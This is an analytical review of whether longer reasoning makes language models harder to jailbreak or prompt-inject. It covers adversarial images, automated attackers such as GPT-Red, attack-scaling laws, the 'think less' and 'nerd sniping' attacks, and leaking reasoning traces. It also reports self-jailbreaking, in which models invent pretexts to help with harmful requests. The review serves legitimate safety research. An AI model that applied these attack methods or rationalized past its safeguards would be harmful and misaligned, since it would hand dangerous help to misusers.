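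The proposed explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), is that extra compute at run time helps more when the training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. A model can follow a rule such as "ignore small disturbances in the picture" only if it can still make sense of the picture after the attack. Otherwise, it reasons from a wrong reading of the picture. The hypothesis therefore predicts that extra compute will help most in models that are already fairly robust.

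One of their demonstrations shows this. They asked several vision models to describe an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the right label from each description. LLaVA-v1.5, which had no adversarial training, described the photograph as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. Delta2, a related model with heavy adversarial training, described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning and the right one with a lot.

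The main experiments compared these two models with a third, FARE, which had light adversarial training. McDonald and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which adjusts the pixels step by step to make the attacker's chosen answer more likely, and counted the steps the attacker needed. As a crude way of adding compute, they included a rule in the prompt and repeated part of it up to five times. For example, the rule might tell the model to trust a written description of a football as round if the picture seemed to conflict with it. The table gives averages over 12 attacks, with a limit on how much the attacker could change each pixel on a scale of 255.

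| Model | Limit 16, no rule | Limit 16, five repeats | Limit 64, no rule | Limit 64, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 5.7 steps | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | No success in 100 | No success in 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

Under the stronger attack, adding the rule meant the attacker needed about two and a half times as many steps against Delta2, while the other two models gained only a few steps. Under the weaker attack, FARE gained more. Both results fit the hypothesis. But repeating a line in the prompt gives the model more text to read without making it reason more, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reasoning compute.

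Another experiment suggests that a rule can be useless to a model that lacks this basic robustness. McDonald and colleagues put text in an image to hijack the model's response, and told the model to describe only the parts of the image that were not text. This rule made the attack much harder against Delta2, made little difference for FARE, and made LLaVA-v1.5 more vulnerable. They also wrote the start of each response for the model in a way that followed the rule, and the rule had little effect without this prewritten opening.

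They then returned to Attack-Bard and let the models reason in words before choosing a label. Accuracy on the attacked images rose from 38% to 44.5% for LLaVA-v1.5, from 56% to 65.5% for FARE and from 62% to 73% for Delta2. Only the last two gains were statistically significant. These results are weaker support than they appear, because the gains amount to 13, 19 and 22 images out of 200, and the difference in significance doesn't show that the last two gains differ from the first.

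The most relevant test used a true reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, with reasoning budgets of up to thousands of tokens per image. More reasoning helped little at first, but it produced significant gains after McDonald and colleagues retrained the model's image-processing component to resist attacks. Given an attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned it four times, described it as absent and gave the wrong answer.

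Even here, more robust models did not always gain more from extra reasoning. Some versions of the retrained model did particularly well on attacked images with a single token of reasoning, then improved little with more. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the possible gain. So reasoning may help most in models of middling robustness, which can make out the content of an attacked image but still make mistakes about it.

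It is also unclear how far the hypothesis extends to text. Zaremba and colleagues found that reasoning helped against soft tokens, even though these are unlike anything in a model's training data. RICH could still account for this result, because the rest of the prompt was ordinary text, including the rule about which part to ignore, so the model could follow it. That explanation seems reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because almost any attack contains some familiar components. McDonald and colleagues conclude that developers should combine adversarial training with extra reasoning, and their results support this at least for images.

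### Results on newer models

Tests from 2026 confirm that reasoning can help, but the benefit varies widely between models. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that one attack's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 99.0% to 33.7% with about 600 tokens of reasoning, while several other leading models gained little protection or became easier to attack. One of the models used only about 120 reasoning tokens at every effort level, so its flat result is weak evidence of what more reasoning would do.

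In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write prompt injections and then froze it, making it a good test of fixed effort. They ran it against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra on a benchmark of agent tasks. Each injection worked 19.4% of the time at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten tries per task, the attacker succeeded on 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6% of tasks. Its success fell as reasoning effort rose, as the asymmetry argument predicts, but the effect was tiny, so a strong attacker can keep nearly all of its success even after it stops adapting.

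The ten-try figures also show that the attacks worked unevenly across tasks. If every try had the same 19.4% chance of success, at least one of ten tries would succeed about 88% of the time. The actual figure was 48.4%, so some tasks must have been easy to attack and others almost immune. Higher effort changed this pattern very little.

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), however, reports that turning on thinking made Qwen-Flash more vulnerable to prompt injection in nearly all scenarios. The suggested reason is that thinking made it better at carrying out the attacker's task but not at recognizing the attack. This is a particular danger for agents because an injection often succeeds only if the agent completes several steps correctly, and a less capable agent might follow the injected instructions but make a mistake before doing any harm.

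*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) may help explain why the results differ so much. It examined how much of an agent's response to an injection is already settled when the agent reads it. With thinking off, the outcome depended mainly on the situation at that point. Turning thinking on moved part of the decision into the reasoning, and the share of the variation that was already settled fell by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The content of the reasoning seemed to matter, but longer output didn't explain the change. Reasoning thus gives the agent another chance to decide how to respond, though it may choose badly.

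### Hidden and plainly stated harm

The clearest recent gain is on requests whose harmful purpose is hard to see. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, split each of 100 harmful requests into fragments that did not reveal its whole purpose. They scattered the fragments through a long book and asked the model to describe the complete procedure. They used the same attack at every level of the model's reasoning effort.

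With texts of 64,000 tokens, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b gave a safe response 12% of the time at low effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. When the researchers supplied only the fragments, without the surrounding book, the rate was 72% at low effort and rose to 92%. Fu and colleagues counted a response as safe unless it fully served the harmful purpose, so a failure to assemble the fragments also counted as safe. Such failures can't explain the improvement, since more reasoning should make assembly easier.

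They also read the reasoning of a smaller model, GPT-oss-20b. In 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort, the model put the pieces together without recognizing that the result was harmful. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that the model used its extra reasoning to notice harm it had missed at low effort.

When the same requests appeared in one piece, the models had little left to work out. Across 15 models, the average rate of safe responses was 100% for the request alone and still 95% when it sat inside a text of 64,000 tokens, so more reasoning had almost no room to help.

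A ceiling can't explain the flat results of Wu and colleagues, though, because Qwen3-8B was still complying with about 30% of harmful requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) offers another explanation. It found that reasoning models mostly stay safe from start to finish, as though they had already decided how to respond. When their reasoning does turn harmful, the answer tends to become more harmful too, and the model rarely recovers. If models don't reconsider their initial decision, longer reasoning won't change the results much.

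*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier work that found a different pattern. Many poorly aligned reasoning models recognized harmful prompts and seemed inclined to refuse for most of their reasoning, but this inclination dropped sharply just before the answer. The accounts differ on when the failure happens, but in both, the cause is not a lack of time to work out what the user wants.

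Reasoning may even make small models more likely to comply with misuse. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, using the same weights. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers at every size. The share rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, although the second increase was not statistically significant. The flat curve for Qwen3-8B is consistent with this result, because Wu and colleagues compared short reasoning with long reasoning and never turned it off.

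These results don't fit the asymmetry argument well. A person who types a harmful request and does nothing else is the weakest possible external adversary, and his effort doesn't grow when the model reasons for longer. If a fixed outside attacker were enough to make extra reasoning protective, plain requests should show a clear benefit, but they show the smallest one. The weak point is premise 3, that the added compute serves the model's defence. This premise holds best when the model has a clear rule, can make sense of its input, and has not yet noticed that the rule applies. Extra reasoning can reveal a jailbreak or a hidden purpose, but a plain request usually leaves the model nothing to discover. A model that complies with one probably has a vague rule or a weak disposition to follow it, and it can't fix either by thinking for longer.

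## Attackers whose effort also grows

The second premise of the asymmetry argument is that giving a model more reasoning compute doesn't increase the pressure on it. Taken literally, this is true of any external adversary, because raising a chatbot's effort setting gives its attackers nothing. But attackers may well decide to pay for more effort themselves, and they too can use the cheaper tokens and better models that let a developer offer long reasoning.

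Experimenters usually choose to hold attacker effort fixed. Many of the clearest gains from reasoning come from tests with saved prompts, which don't change after they fail. The closest real-life case is a casual user who tries three or four phrasings and gives up. His effort depends on his patience, which doesn't increase when the model reasons for longer. A determined attacker tries again after each failure, so a better defence leads him to put in more effort. Zaremba and colleagues hired red-teamers who kept going until they met their quota, so they needed more attempts when the model reasoned for longer but had just as many successes.

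Software lets attackers keep trying with little effort. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, who responded to a model's refusal by having an algorithm send thousands of prompts until the model complied.

### What extra attempts achieve

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, cite work by Hughes and colleagues, who found that attack success follows a power law in the number of attempts. In its usual form, the law is

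−ln S ≈ a · N^(−b)

where S is the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt works, N is the number of attempts per request, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The success rate climbs slowly towards 100%. The table shows hypothetical attacks with b = 0.5. A better defence doubles a from 3 to 6.

| Attempts per request | Success, weaker defence (a = 3) | Success, better defence (a = 6) |
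|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 39% | 15% |
| 100 | 74% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 94% |

The better defence looks twenty times as good on a single attempt, but the two differ little after 1,000 attempts, and the attacker can always make up the difference by making four times as many attempts. A test that allows one attempt per request can therefore make extra reasoning look much more protective than it would be against a persistent attacker.

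### An attacker that learns from its failures

Attempts are also more useful to an attacker if each one builds on the last. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. The attacking model can try a draft on the defending model and use the result to revise it before submitting a final version.

To measure the value of revising, Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker with no special training the same number of queries to use either in independent attempts or in sequence, seeing the result of each attempt. The attack success rate rose with the number of queries in both cases, but it was higher when the attacker worked in sequence, and the difference grew with more queries. The formula for independent attempts therefore underestimates the success rate of an attacker who can learn from earlier results.

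GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI trained it with about as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. GPT-Red trained against a varied group of defending models, which were learning too. It earned rewards for valid attacks that worked, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting the attacks and finishing their original task.

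In smaller controlled runs, the attack success rate repeatedly rose and fell as the attacker found an approach, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Later versions of the attacker were still almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, and defenders trained against an adapting attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

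Wallace and colleagues then tested the finished attacker, GPT-Red, on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 defending. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human competitors when it wrote a single attack and could not query the defender. It did better when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. On ten other tasks that involved stealing simulated data, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the hard ones, while GPT-Red continued to find attacks as it used more tokens. So training affected how much an attacker gained from extra compute.

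The defender gained even more. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, the attacker's average success rate in the competition scenarios was below 4%. This is some reassurance that a defence can improve while its attacker does. However, Wallace and colleagues ran all the defending models at roughly high reasoning effort, so the improvement came from training, not longer reasoning.

GPT-5.6 had also trained against this attacker. The separately trained attacker that Yin and colleagues used got 17.6% of its injections past one of the GPT-5.6 models at high effort. The tasks were different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to judge a model by how well it resists an attacker it trained against.

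OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further improvement from the same approach. The defender withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injection queries, up from 96.23%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. If the queries were independent, an attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 queries would have fallen from 98% to 19%. The attacker could restore the 98% chance by sending about 1,800 queries, which is far too many to type by hand but not many for a program.

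For jailbreaks, the same document uses a measure that accounts for persistence. An attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives unsafe help in none of them. GPT-6 Astra did better on this measure than earlier models. The attackers could adapt over several turns, and OpenAI had kept them out of the model's training, so the result is better evidence of general robustness than a score against GPT-Red.

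### The gap in ability

Attackers can also improve by using a more capable model. Panfilov and colleagues measured this effect by running four automated jailbreak methods on more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They used 22 open models as attackers, after removing the safety training that would have made them refuse, and 29 models as targets. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and counted as successful on a request if any attempt worked.

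As a measure of ability they used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were mostly harder to break. Against a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve in the gap between the two scores. It was high when the attacker was much more capable, fell steeply as the target caught up and overtook it, and levelled off near zero. In symbols,

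logit(S) = k · (logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)) + c

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The typical values for the targets were k = 1.73 and c = −0.79.

Panfilov and colleagues used this curve to forecast how often human red-teamers will succeed, treating their ability as fixed at a score of 89.8%. The predicted success rate is 64% against a model that scores 80%, 31% against one that matches the human score, 11% against one that scores 95%, and below 1% against one that scores 99%. If models improve and human ability does not, people will eventually be unable to jailbreak the models by these methods.

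But an attacker whose score keeps pace with the target's stays at 31%, however capable both become. The forecast therefore depends on the attacker's ability staying fixed, much as the earlier results on reasoning depended on the number of attempts staying fixed. Attackers with access to good models, however, don't have to rely on their own abilities.

The curve does not directly show the effect of reasoning compute, because Panfilov and colleagues compared different models and did not vary how long each one reasoned. It also uses general ability as a proxy for attacking skill. They acknowledge that specialized training could break the pattern, and GPT-Red, which began as GPT-5.5 and became a much better attacker, looks like a case of this. An attacker's success was most closely related to its social science scores, which may reflect skill at persuasion.

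The target's score is also a doubtful proxy for how hard it is to break. Four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to break than their scores implied, and Panfilov and colleagues left all four out of the forecast. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found hardly any relationship between general capability and robustness across models from different developers. In attacks by people in a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes most of the differences to how much effort developers put into their safeguards.

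Both findings could be right, because the S-shaped curve describes how one target fares against better and worse attackers, whereas UK AISI compared targets with very different defences. But UK AISI's result undermines the forecast. If more capable models aren't reliably harder for people to attack today, a developer can't count on general progress to defeat human attackers.

### Reasoning models as attackers

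Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, tested attackers and targets from about the same generation. Four reasoning models each received written instructions to jailbreak nine widely used models, then held ten-turn conversations with them without further human help. For 68 of 70 harmful requests (97.14%), at least one pairing of attacker and target produced the most harmful grade of response. When asked directly, even the weakest target gave that grade of response to only about 4% of the requests.

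The 97.14% is a worst case over 36 pairings, so it overstates how often a typical pairing succeeds. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%. At least one attacker succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of the requests, but against Claude 4 Sonnet on only about 3%, or two requests out of 70.

Hagendorff and colleagues did not vary how long the attackers reasoned, so their results don't show that reasoning compute made the attacks work. Qwen3 235B was also a reasoning model, but it failed, largely because it revealed its plans to the target and sometimes lost track of its role as the attacker. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped after succeeding, in part because it recognized the jailbreak and refused to continue. An attacking model's own safety training can therefore limit the harm it does, although Panfilov and colleagues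 easily removed such training from open models.

The experiment does establish that an attacker no longer needs much skill or time. A person who could once make a few attempts in an evening can now hand the task to a model, and the model's developer will probably give it more reasoning compute next year. At that point, it is no longer reasonable to assume that even an amateur's effort is fixed.

### When both sides spend more

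If attacker and defender both use more compute, the outcome depends on who gains more from it. According to Panfilov and colleagues, early work by Howe and colleagues compared compute used for attacks with compute used for adversarial training, and concluded that the attacker's scaling outpaces the defender's. Those results are for training compute, and reasoning compute could give different ones.

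Military strategists have a more general way to think about this. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to the relative ease of attack and defence as both sides invest more. In one of their models, a computer system contains N hidden flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If they put in efforts A and D, neither larger than N, the attacker can expect to end up with

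S = A · (N − D) / N

usable flaws. Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides make the same effort. When each finds two, the attacker can expect to have 1.6 that the defender missed. When each finds five, he can expect 2.5. But at eight each the number is back to 1.6, and at ten it is zero. Growing investment helps the attacker first, while there are plenty of gaps, and then the defender, who eventually closes them all.

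Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern whenever a well-defended point is safe, the defender has the resources to cover every point, the attacker can find gaps before every point is covered, and a single gap is enough for some success. For a language model, the points would be the inputs that might get past a rule. No developer could check them one by one, but a model that understands a clear rule can resist countless phrasings at once, so complete coverage may be possible for some rules. In OpenAI's tests of whether users can override higher-ranking instructions, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.99% of attacks.

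When the rule is ambiguous, as in Zaremba and colleagues' rewording test, the first of these conditions fails, and the defender may never gain the later advantage.

Missile defence is a case in which the defender's advantage probably never arrives either. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a model in which the expected number of hits on a target is

S = Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, and Q the chance that a missile that gets through hits. If both sides fire ten times as many, the number of hits rises tenfold, because each missile still faces the same number of interceptors.

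Reasoning compute, like the interceptors, is used separately on each attempt, so ten times as many attempts will produce ten times as many successes unless the model reasons for longer each time. If reasoning followed the missile formula, a little more of it per request would offset many more attempts. With interceptors that work 90% of the time, adding one more per missile makes up for a tenfold increase in missiles.

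The returns on reasoning seem much lower. When Zaremba and colleagues transferred human-written attacks between reasoning levels, the attacks' success hardly fell further after the third of five levels. A developer who raises the default effort also pays for longer reasoning on all requests, most of which are innocent, while the attacker pays only for his own requests.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the defender in their software model does better when the two sides tend to discover the same flaws. A developer who attacks its own model first, using the best model it has, will probably find many of the attacks that outsiders with similar models would find later. This supports automated red-teaming whether or not the defending model reasons for longer.

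### Measured expert effort

UK AISI measures real attacks by how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. It has found one for every system it has tested. Its best-known comparison covers attacks for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The attacks succeeded about equally well. The expert could use a publicly known weakness to break the first system but needed a new one for the second.

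Reasoning should not get credit for most of that increase, because companies had also added separate monitoring systems and improved their safety training in the meantime. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team (Davies, 2025), reports that in one model UK AISI tested, breaking the safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. That thirtyfold difference between topics is more likely to come from where the developer concentrated its defences than from how long the model thinks.

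More recent figures are similar. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in spring 2026 UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version. Penligent, a security company, reports that UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours.

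These times may underestimate what an outsider would need. In an earlier collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers unreleased prototypes, let them read the reasoning of its safety monitors and switched off some protections so they could examine others separately. Hours of expert time also leave out the attacker's computing. An expert who spends six hours supervising thousands of automated prompts makes a much greater effort than one who spends six hours typing, so the number of hours can stay constant even when effort increases on both sides.

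A dollar cost can combine different kinds of attacker effort. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and found that it varied more than a hundredfold between models. Its testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That would deter a casual user, but a criminal group or a government could easily afford to spend more.

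## When the model's reasoning serves the attacker

Premise 3 of the asymmetry argument is that added reasoning compute helps the model's defence. Extra reasoning hardly helped against plain harmful requests, which already casts doubt on this premise. Reasoning can also help the attacker. An attacker may get the model to reason less, or to waste its reasoning on something irrelevant. The reasoning itself may contain what the attacker wants, whatever the final answer says. The model may also reason its way to complying without being tricked.

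### Shortened and wasted reasoning

A high effort setting protects a model only if the model then reasons for longer, and that depends partly on the prompt. Zaremba and colleagues exploited this in their "think less" attack, which combined a many-shot attack with a prompt their red-teamers had found that discouraged the o1 models from reasoning. The combination was often much more effective against o1-mini than the many-shot attack alone. It worked less well against o1-preview, whose reasoning it shortened less, although a different prompt might have done better.

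A monitor can catch this attack fairly easily by flagging answers that come after unusually little reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues checked whether the other attacks in the study also worked by shortening the reasoning, and found that most of their attacks hardly changed the amount of reasoning and a few increased it. If the other attacks had worked by shortening it, that would have been more worrying, because longer reasoning would protect a model in principle but attackers would prevent it.

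At every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the most reasoning than in runs with a median amount. The researchers think the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops, and they conjecture that an attacker could cause this deliberately by giving it an absorbing but irrelevant problem. They call this "nerd sniping", and their automated attacker sometimes found such a distraction by chance.

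The comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning made the attacks more likely to succeed, because an especially confusing attack might both prolong the reasoning and succeed more often. Raising the effort level still helped on average, so the result mainly shows that a long reasoning trace isn't necessarily careful.

### Reasoning that leaks

Most robustness tests score only the final answer. This is reasonable when a company hides its model's reasoning, but anyone who runs an open model can read the whole reasoning trace, and some commercial services display it. Wu and colleagues therefore scored the traces of the 12 open models whose final answers had become safer or stayed about as safe with longer reasoning.

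The results reversed. The share of R1-Qwen-14B's traces that were free of the content a prompt injection was meant to elicit fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to less than 20% with 16,000. The same model's robustness to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60%, and the models' robustness to plainly harmful requests fell by 20–40%.

Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. Let pᵢ be the chance that token i is harmful, given a clean trace up to that point. A trace of L tokens stays clean only if every token is clean, which has probability

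(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_L)

If every pᵢ is at least some minimum p, each factor is at most 1 − p, and the whole product is at most (1 − p)^L. The chance of at least one harmful token is therefore at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

The same formula applies to an attacker with repeated tries, except that here each token the model generates counts as a try. If each token carries a risk of at least 1 in 10,000, the bound is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

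The bound assumes that the risk stays above some positive minimum however long the trace gets, which is doubtful. A model that has decided to refuse may spend the rest of its trace on the wording of the refusal, with almost no risk of writing anything harmful. If the risk shrinks fast enough, the total risk can stay well below 100% for a trace of any length. If the risk were constant, a model with 90% clean traces at 100 tokens would have practically none at 16,000. The measured fall on harmful requests was smaller, which suggests that the risk declined along the way, unless nearly all the traces were clean at the start.

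A weaker conclusion holds without any assumption about p. Once a harmful token is in the trace, further reasoning can't remove it, so extending a trace can never improve its score. Some inverse scaling is therefore built into the measure, and the experiment measures its size.

The measure also counts harmful text in the trace, whatever the final answer says. If the model works out the answer to a planted question but leaves it out of its reply, the trace still counts as a failure. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this matters little in practice, because someone who plants an injection usually wants to change the output. Their most dramatic result, the fall from 90% to below 20%, is therefore probably the least important. By contrast, a passcode in a visible trace has already leaked, and if the model works out dangerous instructions there, the reader has them even if the model refuses in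 its final answer.

Hiding the reasoning trace helps, but some agents can call outside software while they reason, and an unsafe call does damage even if nobody reads the trace. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make such calls while reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in every case with 100 tokens of reasoning, but in only about 87% of cases with 8,000. The models had no real tools, so this is only a proof of concept, but it is the most relevant of these results for agents. Attackers can also sometimes extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, entrants got each of two o1 models to reveal its reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

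*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found reasoning traces less safe than final answers, though the difference varied a lot. On a set of jailbreaks, 33.2% of DeepSeek-R1's final answers were safe, but only 18.9% of its traces were. On a broader set of harmful requests, the rates were much closer, at 51.6% and 48.5%. In some cases where only the trace was unsafe, the model worked out how to do what the user wanted, concluded at the end that it shouldn't help, and refused.

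*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of reasoning traces and answers, covering 15 models with 41,000 prompts each. Two AI judges scored every trace and answer on 20 safety principles, from 1 for no concern to 5 for a severe violation. The average trace scored worse than the average answer in all 15 models, but the largest gap was only 0.028 points because most responses raised no concern. A few small models produced most of the serious failures. In some cases, which Li and colleagues call escapes, a harmless-looking trace preceded a harmful answer. A developer therefore can't assume that an answer is safe because its trace looks safe, or the reverse.

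One promising training method sharpens the conflict between safe answers and safe traces. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* describes a small model, SEAR, that is rewarded both for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, up to a cap, and for giving a safe answer. Thinking through what a harmful answer would involve is meant to help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. SEAR balanced safety and helpfulness better than other open models of its size and also resisted attacks that planted harmful text in its reasoning. But its successful reasoning would count as a failure under Wu and colleagues' measure, and anyone who deployed such a model would have good reason to hide the trace.

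### Models that argue themselves into complying

A model can leak information and still give a safe answer. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied models whose reasoning led them to give harmful answers, although the users had not tried to trick them. One model received a request for a strategy to steal credit card details from a shop's customers. Its reasoning identified the problem, but then included the idea that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this, and the model helped.

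Yong and Bach compared ordinary safety-trained chatbots with versions that various developers had further trained to reason, mostly on mathematics, science or code, with no harmful material. They gave both versions the same 313 harmful requests and counted any answer with at least one useful detail as a failure. The failure rate was under 5% for the originals and 60–95% for the reasoning versions. The increase appeared in several model families, in sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

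Only some of these failures were self-jailbreaking, in which a model rationalizes its way past a safety rule. Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to look for sentences that did this, and it found them in 20–60% of the harmful responses, depending on the model. In more than 85% of those responses, the model had correctly noted that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models also classified 95–99% of the requests as unsafe, so they didn't need more time to recognize the harm.

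To find out what the rationalizations do, Yong and Bach identified two patterns in the internal activity of one of the models, s1.1-7B, one linked to complying and one to judging a request harmful. Whenever GPT-5 flagged a sentence as self-jailbreaking, they had the model rewrite it until it no longer counted as such, keeping all the earlier reasoning the same. Across 102 cases, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. The replacements changed the compliance score by −0.2 and the perceived-harm score by 0.1. When the researchers strengthened the perceived-harm pattern after a self-jailbreaking sentence, the model refused more often.

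This is good evidence that the sentences affect the model's internal state, but weaker evidence that they decide the outcome. The compliance score was already strongly positive at the end of the user's request, before the model had reasoned. Training seems to have made the model strongly inclined to help, and the rationalization may have been partly a justification for what it was going to do anyway.

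*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* supports this sceptical reading. The paper trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state at the first reasoning token whether the model would eventually refuse. Across four open models, the classifier was right 76–88% of the time, after adjustment for the unequal numbers of refusals and compliances. The paper also cut reasoning traces off after the first 20% and sampled several endings for each. Endings sampled from the same trace usually had the same outcome, either refusal or compliance.

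They then looked for changes of mind, where the text shifted from favouring refusal to favouring compliance or the reverse, and found them in only 15–34% of traces. For each change, they sampled 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the changes, depending on the model, made no statistically significant difference to the answer. The others almost always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so reasoning does sometimes change a model's decision. These models mostly differ from the ones Yong and Bach studied, and self-jailbreaking may well have more influence in models whose reasoning training included no safety examples.

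Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples of safe reasoning added to its original 1,000 training examples, and its failure rate fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. About 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking sentences, which again suggests that the model's underlying tendency to comply mattered more than the arguments in the trace.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, independently described the same failure and found it even more common. They examined unsafe responses to 2,000 prompts from a jailbreak benchmark and attributed nearly 80% to self-jailbreaking. For DeepSeek-R1 the share was 93.7%. However, they defined self-jailbreaking more broadly. In over 55% of their cases, the model decided it could answer if it added a warning, while only 37–41% involved reinterpreting the request as innocent. Many of the prompts were also deliberate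 jailbreaks, so the excuse did not always come from the model alone.

Mao and colleagues addressed the problem by finding the step where the reasoning went wrong, rewriting it and training the model on the corrected trace. For Qwen3-32B, the average failure rate across five safety tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1%, with almost no loss on mathematics, science and coding. The size of this drop suggests that reasoning about safety sometimes affects the model's answer, rather than always justifying a decision already made. But the training also included safe final answers, so it could have directly changed the model's willingness to comply.

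### How harmful the help is

An attack success rate usually counts a vague hint and a detailed plan as the same failure. If reasoning makes a model better at most tasks, it could make harmful answers rarer but more useful to the attacker.

Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that a model's reasoning can help an attacker. They took harmful requests that both DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, had answered unsafely, and had two automated graders rate how helpful each answer was. R1's answers scored higher, even though R1 had responded safely more often across the full set of requests (51.6%, compared with 38.8% for V3). In another test, the models tried to trick a simulated victim into revealing information or running malicious software. A grader scored their persuasiveness from 0 to 5, and R1 averaged 3.78, compared with 2.58 for V3.

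R1 differs from V3 in its training as well as in its reasoning, and automated graders may give higher scores to long, well-organized answers. Switching reasoning on and off within the same model is a better test. *SafeRBench* (2025) did this with several sizes of Qwen3. Reasoning made unsafe responses less common and less actionable in the medium-sized models, but riskier and more actionable in the 235-billion-parameter model. The smallest model also became riskier. Reasoning therefore doesn't always make harmful help more harmful, but a falling success rate alone can't establish that a capable model has become safer, because fewer harmful answers can do just as much damage in total if each one is worse.

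### An outside request and an inside failure

Self-jailbreaking is hard to place on either side of the asymmetry argument. It is misuse, because a user asks for something harmful, but the model invents the pretext for complying, such as a fictional setting or a job that would justify the user's request. In an ordinary jailbreak, the user supplies that pretext.

Yong and Bach tested this similarity by adding sentences from s1.1-7B's traces to harmful requests. The combined prompts got past the safety training of both the original model and a model from another family, so the same sentences served as the model's reasoning and as an external attack. A failure can therefore involve both misuse and internal optimization, because the first term describes who wants the harmful result and the second describes what finds the way to it. Even if an experiment holds the attacker's effort fixed, the total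 pressure towards failure may change, because the model's reasoning may add to it.

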